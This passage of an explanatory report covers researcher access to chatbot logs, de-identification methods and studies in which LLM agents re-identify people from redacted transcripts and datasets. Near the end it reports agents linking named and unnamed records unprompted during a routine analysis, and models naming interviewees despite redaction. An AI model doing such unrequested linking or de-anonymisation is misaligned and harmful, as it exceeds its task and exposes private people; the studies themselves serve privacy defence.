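Companies may also interpret "data" narrowly, since the DSA doesn't define it. Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that companies reduce it to anonymous totals in ready-made datasets. An investigator who asked for conversations might be offered only a table of conversation counts.

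### Researcher access in the UK and the US

The UK has the power to create a similar system but, as of September 2026, no working one. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers write rules that would give researchers information from services covered by the Online Safety Act. A taskforce of academics spent a year on how to improve access to social media data and still found "significant barriers" (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Even if ministers adopted a scheme, it might not cover private companion apps, which the rules on children's deaths might not cover either.

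Researchers in the US have no federal right of this kind. Senators first proposed the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in 2021. Their 2023 version would have required platforms to supply data to research projects approved by the National Science Foundation, but Congress didn't pass it. The bill would also have left out ordinary chatbots, because it covered services on which users mainly look at one another's posts. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires companies to report annual figures on referrals to crisis services, but not to supply transcripts.

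An American researcher can apply under Article 40, because applicants need not be based in the EU. But the request must concern risks in the EU, and the coordinator must be satisfied with the arrangements for sending personal data abroad.

### Voluntary partnerships

When a company shares data by choice, it can select the researchers, the records and often the research question. It can protect itself even when all the researchers are honest, by choosing a team that wants to study how students revise for exams over one that wants to study suicide.

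Social media companies have made such agreements for longer, and the data they provide can be incomplete. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given to researchers studying misinformation left out about half of its US users, the ones whose political leanings it could not determine. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed the problem because the figures did not match a report that Facebook had published separately, a comparison that researchers with only the company's dataset could not have made.

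Meta's partnership with academics on the 2020 US election had stronger safeguards. The academics had the final say over their papers, and Meta did not pay them. But Meta employees handled the raw data, and the academics depended on them to learn what data the company had. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin–Madison professor and the project's independent observer, judged the research sound but called the arrangement "independence by permission". Other researchers later pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its news feed during one of the experiments, which might have affected the results. The results of a chat log study could be affected in the same way if the company updated its model partway through and did not tell the researchers when.

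OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a joint study of emotional reliance on ChatGPT in 2025. OpenAI ran automated classifiers over nearly 40 million interactions, while MIT led a four-week experiment with about 1,000 volunteers. Nobody read the 40 million interactions, which protected users' privacy but meant the outside researchers could not check whether a classifier had misread a particular conversation.

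Companies can end voluntary access when it becomes inconvenient. Twitter stopped offering academics free data in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking popular posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A study that follows users over several years would be particularly vulnerable to such a decision.

Voluntary agreements still have the advantage of speed. A company that wanted to know why its chatbot had failed could give a psychiatrist the relevant logs within weeks if the user consented, and could include hidden instructions that it would fight to keep out of court.

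### The companies' case for caution

AI companies have good reasons not to give every academic access to private chats. In the best-known misuse of social media data, Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, used a Facebook app in 2014 to collect information about people who took his quiz and their friends. His company passed data on as many as 87 million people to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later paid $5 billion to settle the FTC's privacy case against it. Article 40 excludes researchers with commercial interests, but the delegated regulation accepts a declaration as evidence of independence, so the exclusion partly relies on applicants telling the truth.

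The risk of a breach also grows with the number of research teams that hold the data. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* describes a 2025 survey in which 116 researchers answered questions about their needs under Article 40. If even 50 teams each received a separate extract of chats about mental illness, attackers could try to steal the chats from 50 places, some of them less secure than OpenAI's own servers. A single data enclave for all the teams would reduce that risk.

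Data protection law is a stronger objection to voluntary sharing than to sharing required by law. A company that shares Europeans' chats voluntarily needs its own legal basis under the GDPR, and a stricter one for chats about health or sexuality. A request under Article 40(4) of the DSA creates a legal duty to provide the data, and under the delegated regulation this can cover sensitive categories too. OpenAI could still argue that a request was too broad, but it could not treat the GDPR as a general bar. Keller quotes the EU's data protection supervisor, who warned companies not to avoid accountability "on the pretext of safeguarding the rights of others".

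Trade secrets are another concern, because a rival could use chat logs to help train its own model. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) links platforms' growing restrictions on data to this fear. Weller noted that some platforms sell their data to paying customers while calling it too sensitive to share with researchers. This criticism applies more to social networks than to most chatbot companies.

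### Legal protection for researchers

Under Article 40, a company can't add its own conditions on personal data to those in the coordinator's request. If someone accuses the researchers of misconduct, the coordinator must hear their side before ending their access. Under a voluntary agreement, researchers have only the protection in the contract. People who collect data without permission are in an even weaker position. Keller notes that X has used a US anti-hacking law to sue public-interest researchers.

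Researchers may also have to protect the logs and their interview notes from demands in lawsuits. If a user donated his chats to a study and later sued OpenAI, the company's lawyers might demand the team's notes from interviews with him. In the US, a Certificate of Confidentiality from the National Institutes of Health bars researchers from disclosing identifiable records in a lawsuit unless the participant consents. Health studies that the institutes fund receive one automatically, and others can apply.

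In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour", in which AI companies would promise not to sue researchers, or close their accounts, for testing models in good faith. Researchers do face this risk, since someone who imitates a suicidal user a thousand times may look like they are breaking the rules. But the promise would only cover tests in which researchers create the conversations themselves, and would not give them access to other people's chat logs.

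A safe harbour would still help an investigator who already had the brother's log. The investigator could send his messages to the chatbot again and count how often it endorsed his fears, without having their account suspended partway through. The results would apply to the current system, which may differ from the one he used.

### Terms for an access agreement

An agreement should first ensure that the company does not choose the researchers. CDT Europe's *Submission to European Commission Delegated Act on DSA Article 40 Data Access* (2023) proposed an independent advisory body with its own legal status and annual budget. The delegated regulation instead lets coordinators consult independent experts. In a voluntary programme, the company could pay into a fund, and a panel of scientists, clinicians and people who have experienced harm could choose the projects. The panel should check applicants'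 funding and business ties itself, and give reasons when it rejects someone.

Researchers need the right to publish whatever they find. The company could have 30 days to read a draft and point out personal details, security weaknesses or specific trade secrets. It should have to identify the exact passages it objects to, and an outside referee should settle any disagreement. Without a deadline, a company could delay an unwelcome paper until the model it describes has been withdrawn.

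A record of exclusions should list how many chats the company left out of the extract and why. Suppose that 100,000 chats mention suicide and the company removes 8,000 of them as too sensitive. If the chatbot answered badly in 2,000 of the remaining 92,000, the failure rate appears to be 2.2 percent. If it also answered badly in 2,000 of the removed chats, the true rate is 4 percent. Readers couldn't see those answers in the record, but they could see that enough chats were missing to affect the result, and a referee could inspect a random sample of the missing chats. The record should also cover deleted and temporary chats and give the dates of any model updates during the period. The company should keep the extract until other scientists have had time to repeat the analysis.

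Both researchers and companies should face penalties. A researcher who tries to identify a user, copies the logs or passes them to a business should lose access and face a claim for damages, and the university should have to report the breach. A company that knowingly supplies a false or incomplete extract should have to pay for the work to be redone and let the researchers say publicly what happened. The DSA already allows the EU to fine companies that obstruct research. The EU's €120 million penalty against X in 2025 was partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. Under a voluntary agreement, companies face such penalties only if the contract includes them.

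## Removing identifying details from conversations

A chat log usually contains many names, so someone should remove identifying details before more people read it. This makes readers less likely to recognise the user or anyone the user mentions, though they still might. It can also destroy evidence, because the ages, dates and places that help identify people also help establish what happened.

### From a list of identifiers to a checked file

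Removing identifying details starts with listing them. For a single log, someone who knows the user is the best person to help write the list. In the invented case, the sister could supply the names of relatives and colleagues, her brother's old addresses and his nicknames for people, and a program could then search the log for each one. The list should also include account numbers, internet addresses, file names, photographs and anything recorded about him in the chatbot's memory.

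A program then looks for details that nobody thought to list. Some programs use fixed rules, which work well for anything with a regular format, such as an email address or a phone number. Names have no regular format, so finding them takes a trained model that uses the surrounding words, for example to tell a woman called Rose from a flower. Researchers can run both kinds and remove anything that either finds, which misses fewer identifying details but also removes more harmless text.

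They must also decide what to replace each identifier with. The table shows the main options applied to an invented message from the brother in week 4.

| Method | The message afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | I'm 34 and I teach chemistry at the high school in Harlow Falls. On Tuesday 3 March my neighbour Tom Reyes followed me home in his grey car, KTR 4471. My sister Anna says Tom was at work. |
| Deletion | I'm ___ and I teach chemistry at the high school in ___. On ___ my neighbour ___ followed me home in his grey car, ___. My sister ___ says ___ was at work. |
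| Labels | I'm [age] and I teach chemistry at the high school in [town]. On [date] my neighbour [person] followed me home in his grey car, [plate]. My sister [person] says [person] was at work. |
| Consistent pseudonyms | I'm 34 and I teach chemistry at the high school in Ashby. On Tuesday 3 March my neighbour Mark Ellis followed me home in his grey car, ZXW 2205. My sister Ruth says Mark was at work. |
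| Generalisation | I'm in my thirties and I teach at a school in a small town. In early March a neighbour followed me home in his car. My sister says the neighbour was at work. |
| Rewriting | A teacher in his thirties believes that a neighbour followed him home, although a relative disagrees. |

Labels are easier to read than gaps, but they don't show who is who. In the labelled version, the last sentence could mean that the sister was at work. In an example from OpenAI's announcement of its redaction tool, the writer and recipient of an email also get identical labels. The tool also masked a product's launch date, which identified nobody.

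Consistent pseudonyms solve this by giving each person the same false name across the whole log, including both of the brother's accounts. If the program handled each chat separately, Tom might become Mark one week and Peter the next, and a reader would not notice that the brother's suspicion had settled on one man. Realistic false names also make it harder for a reader to pick out a real name that the program missed. But pseudonyms don't change the brother's age or the date, so researchers usually need other methods as well.

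Generalisation replaces an exact detail with a broader one. Rewriting goes further, and a language model can do it quickly, but it changes the evidence. The brother stated as fact that Tom had followed him, but the rewritten version says he "believes" it, which would mislead a researcher who wanted to know how firmly he held the idea. Rewriting is better suited to published examples than to the file researchers analyse.

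People then have to check the result. They can estimate a program's error rate from a random sample, but checking a sample isn't enough to make one person's log safe. If 28 of the brother's 3,000 messages still contained an identifier, reviewers who read 300 at random would have about a 5 percent chance of missing all 28. For a single incident, someone who already has permission to see the original should read the whole log. That would take about twelve and a half hours at 15 seconds a message, but nobody could do the same for 20 million chats.

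### How much current tools miss

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that finds personal details in text. It is small enough to run on a laptop, so a donor could use it before uploading anything. It labels eight kinds of detail: the names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses and dates of private people, as well as account numbers and secrets such as passwords. It has no label for jobs, illnesses or family relationships, which often make someone recognisable in a long conversation.

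In a technical description of the model, OpenAI (2026) reports recall, the share of true identifiers the model finds. OpenAI counted tokens (words or parts of words), so the figures are only a rough guide to how many complete names and addresses the model catches.

| Test text | Recall |
|---|---|
| A large benchmark of synthetic text in several languages | 98.0% |
| Synthetic medical and legal questions | 79.5% |
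| The same, after extra training on a tenth of the training examples | 96.0% |
| Short English examples with a clue before the identifier | 86.3% |
| The same, with the clue after the identifier | 70.5% |
| The same, with no clue | 58.4% |

A clue is a phrase such as "my home landline number". OpenAI reports no test on real chatbot conversations. The medical and legal questions are probably the closest match, because people describe their problems in their own words, as they do with a chatbot, though OpenAI attributes some of the model's misses on this set to unusual account numbers. The model's precision on the set was only 41 percent, but this is less of a concern for chat logs. The set counts only details about the person asking the question as correct, so the model lost marks for finding other people's names, which should also be removed from a chat log.

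The model found between 89 and 99 percent of the names in the short examples. It was much worse at addresses, finding 21 percent when given no clue and only 41 percent when given one beforehand. It found between 22 and 89 percent of dates.

The model also misses more identifying details when the writing is unusual. Recall fell to 67 percent when the writer spelled out digits as words, and to 63 percent with odd spacing. The model did poorly when someone gave a detail a code word early in a conversation and revealed the detail much later. People who think they are under surveillance might well write in these ways. In a test of 13 languages, recall ranged from 80 percent for Hausa, which is widely spoken in Nigeria, to 93 percent for Portuguese. OpenAI warns that the model may miss uncommon names, initials and regional naming customs, so it may give the least protection to people whose names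 were rare in its training data.

Extra training helps a great deal, as the medical and legal test shows. A research team could label some of its own logs by hand, train Privacy Filter on part of that set and measure recall on the rest. OpenAI's announcement says that the model is "not an anonymization tool", and the company recommends testing it on the kind of text it will handle and keeping human review for sensitive material.

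Even a tool with very high recall leaves identifiers in many logs. If a log has 50 identifiers and the tool has a 98 percent chance of catching each one, the chance that it catches all of them is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. It would therefore miss at least one in about 64 percent of such logs. With recall of 96 percent, that figure rises to 87 percent. With recall of 79.5 percent, the tool would miss about ten identifiers per log on average, and its chance of catching all 50 would be roughly one in 100,000. It would need recall of about 99.9 percent to bring the risk of missing any below 5 percent.

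Human checking makes a large difference. If a tool caught 98 percent of identifiers and a reviewer then found nine out of ten of those it missed, the chance that any remained would fall from 64 percent to about 10 percent.

These calculations assume that misses are independent, which isn't quite true. A model that fails to recognise an unusual surname once will tend to miss it again in the same log. More logs would therefore have no identifying details left than the formula suggests, but the others would contain the same name many times. The harm also depends on which detail remains, since a common first name reveals much less than a home address.

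### Project Lily

Hundreds of contractors already read ChatGPT conversations that have been through a filter. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the technology news site 404 Media, reported that OpenAI pays them to rate the chatbot's replies so that it can improve its models. The contractors can read whole conversations but don't see usernames. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. 404 Media saw leaked documents and real prompts, some of which included sensitive personal information.

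A chatbot's memories of a user can also contain identifying details. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the contractors see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live. An investigator would want that summary too, so whoever prepares the log has to de-identify it as carefully as the messages and use the same pseudonyms in both.

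Neither report says how often identifying details get past the filter. The recall figures for the public version of Privacy Filter may not show this either, because OpenAI says it uses a specially trained version in its own work. Still, OpenAI can't easily argue against research access by saying that filtered conversations are too private for any outsider, because under Project Lily it pays hundreds of outsiders to read them. It could reply that the contractors work under its control, but that is a reason to put strict controls on researchers rather than exclude them.

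### The US health-privacy standard

The best-known American standard for de-identification is part of the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). The rule covers most healthcare providers, health insurers and the businesses that handle patient records for them. It doesn't normally apply to what someone types into ChatGPT at home, but it would apply to a copy of the brother's log in his hospital records, or to a chatbot that a clinic provided for its patients. Researchers the rule doesn't cover can adopt the standard voluntarily.

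eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, the federal government's online text of the rule, offers two ways to meet it. One is to remove 18 kinds of identifier. These include names, phone numbers, email and internet addresses, account numbers, number plates, full-face photographs and any other unique code or characteristic. Places smaller than a state must go, apart from the first three digits of a postcode in areas with more than 20,000 people. Dates directly related to the patient must lose everything except the year, and ages over 89 must go into a single group.

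The limits on dates and places deal with indirect identifiers. The Department of Health and Human Services cites estimates that full date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code together single out more than half of US residents. If the date is reduced to the year and the ZIP code to its first three digits, the estimate drops to about 0.04 percent.

Under HIPAA's Safe Harbor method, removing all 18 listed types of identifier isn't enough if the organisation knows that what remains could identify someone. HHS gives the example of a patient who was in the news for giving birth to an unusually large number of babies at once. A chat log connected to a widely reported death could fail this test for the same reason, even with all names removed.

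The list fits the brother's message badly. Following it would remove his sister's name, the town, and the day and month, but not his age. Tom's name and number plate could also stay, because the list covers the patient's relatives, employers and household members but not the neighbours. HHS notes that other confidentiality concerns may justify removing more names, and an accusation of stalking surely justifies removing Tom's.

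The alternative is to ask an expert in statistical methods. The expert must find a "very small" risk that the expected recipient could identify anyone from the data, either alone or combined with other reasonably available information, and must document the analysis. HHS sets no numerical limit for this risk. Some experts certify data only for a fixed period, because new information may later make people easier to identify. This method suits chat logs better than the list does, since the expert can consider who will read the log and under what conditions. For example, an expert might accept real dates in a file for three supervised researchers but not in a public file.

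### Pseudonymous and anonymous data in Europe

The GDPR distinguishes pseudonymous from anonymous data and has no list of identifiers. In pseudonymous data, codes replace names, but someone keeps the information needed to reverse them. Anonymous data no longer relate to an identifiable person, so the GDPR doesn't apply to them. Pseudonymous data are personal data for whoever can reverse the codes, but until recently it was less clear whether they were personal data for everyone else.

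*EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025), a September ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, explains that coded data are not personal data for every person in every case, because the coding may prevent a recipient from working out who anyone is. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that handles failing banks, had collected comments from the former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank and sent some, in coded form, to the consultancy Deloitte without telling the commenters it would. The SRB still had to tell them about the transfer. That duty depended on whether the SRB could identify them when it collected their comments, not on whether Deloitte could do so later.

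The court also held that an opinion is necessarily linked to the person who expresses it. On that reasoning, much of what people tell a chatbot relates to them even if it contains no facts about their lives.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, applies the ruling to the GDPR in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, each organisation would assess whether it could identify anyone by means it is reasonably likely to use. In one example, a hospital sends excerpts of patient records to an independent research institute. Because the institute decides for itself how to use the excerpts, it assesses whether it could identify the patients. A firm that analyses data on a client's instructions would have to assess whether the client could identify anyone.

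Whether a chat log counts as personal data may depend on who receives it. If a European user's chat went to a contractor acting on OpenAI's instructions to rate replies, it would probably count as personal data even if the contractor didn't know who wrote it. The same chat might be anonymous for an independent university team. OpenAI would have to tell users about the recipients in either case. Constantin reports that OpenAI didn't answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users that people may read their chats, and pointed to a help page only after the article appeared.

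The EDPB proposes three tests for anonymity: nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or infer facts about the person from it. Data that pass all three are safely anonymous, but failing any one means further analysis is needed. It warns that identification is generally more likely to succeed with detailed records about individuals, and 3,000 messages by one man are a very detailed record.

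A French case suggests how a court might treat such a log. In February 2026 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, considered databases of coded records covering 13.4 million medical consultations and customers at 8,500 pharmacies. Stalla-Bourdillon (2026) explains in *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* that the records included ages, illnesses, prescriptions and dates. The French regulator had found that someone with ordinary spreadsheet software could reconstruct a patient's path through the health system. The court agreed that the records were personal data, even though nobody had identified a patient. A chat log that follows one man's life for 11 weeks resembles those records, but it also contains his own words.

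Stalla-Bourdillon argues that people should be wary when someone claims to have anonymised free text, including chatbot prompts, by removing direct identifiers and generalising a few indirect ones. She also describes a UK Court of Appeal ruling that limits how much a company can gain from coding its data. Hackers had collected card numbers from a retailer, mostly without the cardholders' names. The court held that the retailer had a duty to protect the data even if the hackers couldn't identify the cardholders.

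The European rules may still change. The EDPB's draft was open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The European Commission has also proposed changing the definition of personal data. In October 2026 the member states agreed to keep the existing definition, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. In the meantime, researchers in Europe would be safest to treat a de-identified log as personal data and make sure they have a legal basis for using it.

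### What redaction does to the evidence

Removing ages hinders an investigation most when the user is a child. If "I'm 14" becomes "I'm [age]", a reader can see that the user gave an age but not that they told the chatbot they were a minor. The judge in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits said a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor. Removing mentions of homework, a class teacher or a parent's permission would hide weaker signs that a user is a minor.

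Dates show how quickly a crisis grew. The Raine family's complaint relies on them to allege that OpenAI's systems flagged a growing number of messages each week. Without dates, researchers would see only the total of 377 flagged messages and couldn't tell a rapid increase from messages spread evenly over two years. The time of day matters too, because a week of messages sent at four in the morning suggests that the user had stopped sleeping, which could be part of the cause of the crisis.

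Dates also help investigators establish which version of a system was running. An investigator who knew only that a reply came from 2025 couldn't tell whether ChatGPT wrote it before or after that October's update for users in distress.

If a program replaces "my sister" and "my doctor" with the same label, a reader can't tell whether the chatbot encouraged a user to distrust his family or his treatment. Places and number plates also connect the log to outside records. Suppose the user called the police about a grey car on the evening of 3 March. The police record would have the time, the street and perhaps the plate. If the log had none of these, nobody could tell whether he called before or after the chatbot agreed that the car was following him.

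Redaction can make a chatbot look worse than it was. A rule that deletes every phone number would delete a crisis line's number from the chatbot's replies, and with it some of the evidence that the chatbot had directed the user to help. OpenAI's Privacy Filter is designed to remove only private numbers, but OpenAI acknowledges that it sometimes removes public information. OpenAI also warns that too much redaction can remove context needed for auditing. This happened with the first version of the 20 million chats that OpenAI gave the publishers.

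### Keeping some of the evidence

Researchers can preserve the time between events by shifting every date in a log by the same amount. If the shift is a whole number of weeks, the days of the week also stay the same. With a shift of five weeks, Tuesday 3 March becomes Tuesday 7 April, and a hospital admission on 21 April moves to 26 May, still seven weeks later.

The program has to shift the dates that people write in their messages as well as the timestamps. If it misses one, a reader can compare that date with the message's shifted timestamp and work out the true date of everything else. This is a serious weakness because Privacy Filter has poor recall for dates without a contextual clue. Public holidays, news stories and birthdays can also reveal the shift. A shifted date may fall on the wrong side of a software update, so the file should record the model version separately, even though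 the version reveals the approximate date.

Age bands preserve some of the evidence about minors if their boundaries are well chosen. One of HHS's examples puts a 15-year-old in an "under 21" group, which would hide that he was a child. For a study of chatbots, bands such as under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17 and 18 to 24 would be more useful. The file should record the age the user told the chatbot separately from the age in the company's records, because investigators often need to know what information about the user's age the chatbot had.

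With these changes, the brother's message might read: "I'm [25 to 34] and I teach at a school in Town 1. On Tuesday 7 April my neighbour Person 2 followed me home in his grey car, Plate 1. My sister Person 3 says Person 2 was at work." A researcher could follow Person 2 through the log and count the weeks until the brother went into hospital, but couldn't match the message to a police record.

Checking a coded conversation against outside records requires a key, a separate file listing the true names, places and plates behind the codes, along with the size of the date shift. Somebody outside the research team should hold it, perhaps a clinician or a hospital's data office. The researcher could ask whether the police received a call about Plate 1 on the day of a particular message. The key holder could look up the record and answer yes or no, or say that the call came 40 minutes after the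 chatbot's reply. The researcher would learn the order of events without learning the date or the neighbour's name.

The HIPAA rule lets an organisation keep a key linking codes to people if it doesn't share the method of reversing the codes or use them for anything else. The codes can't come from information about the person, so initials aren't allowed. In Europe, however, the log remains personal data for anyone who can use the key. A thief with both the log and the key could reverse every code, so they should be kept on separate systems with different people in charge. Destroying the key removes that danger, but nobody can check the log against outside records any more.

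Some investigations need the real dates throughout, for example to compare hundreds of replies with a company's list of updates. The HIPAA rule allows this in a "limited data set", which omits names, street addresses, phone numbers and other direct identifiers but can keep ages, full dates and towns. Recipients may use it only for research, public health or running health services, and must sign an agreement not to identify or contact anyone in it. Researchers could use the same terms for chat logs that HIPAA doesn't cover. The brother's message would then keep 3 March and Harlow Falls, and his privacy would depend much more on who was allowed to read it.

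## How often de-identified conversations are traced back to a person

The brother's message contains no names, but if it keeps 3 March and Harlow Falls, a reader might find the teacher by checking the school's website. The town may have only one male chemistry teacher in his early thirties. Researchers use the term re-identification for linking a de-identified record to the person it came from.

Indirect identifiers like these narrow a search quickly. Suppose that five details about a man each fit one person in 50. If the details are unrelated, any two of them fit one person in 2,500, and all five fit about one in 312 million, or roughly one person in the United States. Real details overlap (most chemistry teachers also have a degree, for example), so singling someone out usually takes a few more. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites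 research on mobile phone records in which four places and times were enough to single out 95 percent of people. Naming the person still requires a second source that contains both the details and the name.

### Search logs and film ratings

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by roughly 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Within days, reporters at The New York Times traced one set of searches to a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, who had looked up local services and people with her surname.

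In 2006 Netflix published film ratings by about 500,000 subscribers. Two years later Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, then at the University of Texas at Austin, showed that someone who knew roughly how a subscriber had rated a few films, and when, could usually find that subscriber's record. They also matched some records to public profiles on the film website IMDb.

These attacks took expertise or many hours of reading. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated them with AI agents, which are language models that can run programs or search the web on their own. In the Netflix test, an agent received a few of one subscriber's ratings, with errors added, and had to find that subscriber among 1,000. With only two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79.2 percent of the time, compared with 56 to 60 percent for the 2008 method and 53.3 percent for Claude 4.5.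 With eight ratings, all three succeeded at least 97 percent of the time. The agents' main advantage was that they needed only plain-language instructions, whereas an expert had to design and tune the 2008 method.

For the AOL test, Ko and colleagues removed search histories in which users had looked up their own names. They then chose 40 that often mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. An agent with web search identified 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public sources. The success rate for ordinary AOL users would be lower, because the team picked unusually revealing histories.

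Lermen and colleagues argue that language models use the same clues as a skilled investigator and mainly reduce the cost. Their agent cost between $1 and $4 per person, and another researcher's cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. At those prices, trying to identify the people behind 1,000 short transcripts would cost between $500 and $4,000.

### Anthropic's published interviews

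On 4 December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after redacting some identifying details. An AI interviewer questioned 1,000 members of the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. Several teams have since tried to identify the interviewees.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used a model to search the scientists' transcripts for mentions of specific published work, and it picked out 24. A second model searched the web for that work and rated seven matches as "very high" in confidence. Li checked these by hand and accepted six, or 25 percent of the 24. Some matches were to dissertations, which have a single author. A match to a paper with several authors only narrows the search to that group, so Li did not necessarily identify six people.

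Lermen and colleagues had an agent try to identify 33 scientists from interviews about their past research. It named 11 people, but two did not fit what the interviewee had said. That left nine, or 27 percent of the 33.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, searched for all 1,250 interviewees. In the first round, the model reported a confident match for 124 transcripts, but 60 of these matches were only to Anthropic's dataset online and three were to a business. Wen and Li reran those 60, which brought the number of transcripts linked to a named person to 72. They then repeated each search up to four times and kept a match only if the same person came up at least three times, at least twice with high confidence. This left 42 of the 72. A separate search, which looked for interviewees' published work without asking who they were, added one more, for a total of 43, or 3.4 percent of the dataset.

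| | Matches | Share of transcripts searched | Share of all 125 scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 6 | 25% of 24 | 4.8% |
| Lermen and colleagues | 9 | 27% of 33 | 7.2% |
| Wen and Li | 43 | 3.4% of 1,250 | Not reported |

The rates differ so much because they were calculated for different groups of people. The two higher rates cover only scientists who described their research, and scientists are easier to identify because they publish detailed accounts of their research under their own names. Most of Wen and Li's 1,250 interviewees had other jobs. Their rate is more useful for deciding whether to publish a collection that covers many occupations, but it understates the risk to a scientist who has just described a paper.

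The sample of 24 transcripts is also small. The 95 percent Wilson confidence interval for six out of 24 runs from about 12 to 45 percent, if the transcripts are typical of similar interviews. For nine out of 33 it runs from about 15 to 44 percent, so the two results are consistent.

Nobody can check these matches against an official list of interviewees, because Anthropic has not published one. Repeating a search shows whether a model is consistent, but a model can name the same wrong person four times. Wen and Li's rule may also have excluded some correct matches. Ko and colleagues also matched six scientists, but they can't tell whether these are the same six Li matched, because neither team discloses names. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) counted 53 identifiable transcripts among the same 1,250, because it included cases in which the search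 led to a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University worked on three of these studies, so those three are not fully independent of each other.

The day after the release, Li told Anthropic about the matches and suggested that it withdraw the data and ask the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified its description of the dataset but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026. Yet the AI interviewer had assured participants from the general workforce that nobody would attribute their answers to them. People who donate chat logs could easily take such a promise to mean that nobody can identify them.

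### A test with known answers

Wen and Li created a test called AgentDoxx, for which they knew every answer, so that they could measure success accurately. They began with 822 real people who had taken questions from the public on Reddit's r/IAmA forum, identified themselves and linked to websites about themselves. One model collected facts from those websites, and another used them to write a fictional interview with each person about AI at work. The researchers then removed names and other direct identifiers. When 30 people tried to tell 50 of these interviews from 50 of Anthropic's real ones, they were right 49.3 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

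Wen and Li tested 15 combinations of model, reasoning setting, and web search (on or off). In each, they told the model to identify the interviewee and hid any search results that came from the forum.

The best five configurations correctly identified the person in 47.0 to 48.3 percent of the interviews, or around 390 people each. Two of the five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. Anyone can download such a model and run it privately, so its developer can't detect this kind of misuse by monitoring accounts.

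Three of the open-weight models also identified between 15 and 28 percent of the interviewees without web search, using only what they had learned in training. Disconnecting a computer from the internet would therefore reduce the risk but not remove it.

With web search, the hardest step was getting the right person's name to appear in the results, which the best configuration did for 53.3 percent of interviews. Once the name appeared, models gave the right answer 91.2 percent of the time. This suggests that people with little about them online are much harder to identify. On average, a configuration confidently named the right person in 51 percent of interviews with professors but only 6 percent of those with actors. Wen and Li suggest this is because a professor's publications point to one person, while an actor shares credits with a large cast.

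The models also named many of the wrong people. For the six configurations best at judging their own answers, 18 to 45 percent of all suggested names were correct, compared with 89 to 97 percent of the names rated with high confidence. An attacker could use these ratings to discard most of the mistakes. A careless attacker might still publish the wrong name, leaving a stranger to explain someone else's conversations about suicide or delusions.

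### Defences against identification

Wen and Li tried several defences on 143 of the interviews, using 12 of the configurations. At least one configuration had already identified the person in each of these interviews, so the success rate before any defence was high by design.

| Defence | Average success across the 12 configurations |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original redaction | 75.1% |
| Masking names and other entities | 62.0% |
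| Masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| Removing passages that a trained model marked as risky | 35.1% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 34.2% |
| Instructing the attacker's model to protect privacy | 21.6% |

Masking works much like the redaction tools in the previous section. After masking, at least one configuration still identified the person in 122 of the 143 interviews (85.3 percent). The sample included only interviews in which at least one configuration had already identified the person, so this figure is not an estimate for interviews in general, but it shows that masking does little to protect people who are already identifiable. A phrase describing someone's role, project and years of work may contain no name for the program to mask.

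False details worked better on average. Wen and Li replaced facts about each person with plausible alternatives. In 44 of the 143 interviews, no configuration could identify the person, but at least one succeeded in the other 99 (69 percent). Several models detected that the false details contradicted the rest of the interview and treated them as transcription errors.

This defence would also ruin a log as evidence. If a false date put the brother's hospital admission before the chatbot first agreed that someone was following him, the chatbot would appear to have had no part in his breakdown.

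The privacy instruction told the models not to identify anyone or help others do so. It produced the lowest average success rate, but the person's name still appeared in the search results in 43.8 percent of attempts, down from 76.6 percent. When the models declined to name anyone, they still described the person's distinguishing details 58 percent of the time. Llama 4 Maverick did slightly better with the instruction than without it. An attacker who controls the model can also leave the instruction out.

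A privacy instruction is more useful for researchers who don't want to identify anyone. Ko and colleagues gave AI agents pairs of small tables, one with names and one without, that had one person in common, and asked only for a routine analysis. Claude 4.5 linked that person's two records in 46 of 60 cases, and GPT-5 did so in eight. With the instruction, Claude's rate fell from 77 to 7 percent and GPT-5's to zero. A team that uses an AI agent to compare chat logs with hospital records should therefore explicitly forbid such linking, even if everyone on the team is honest.

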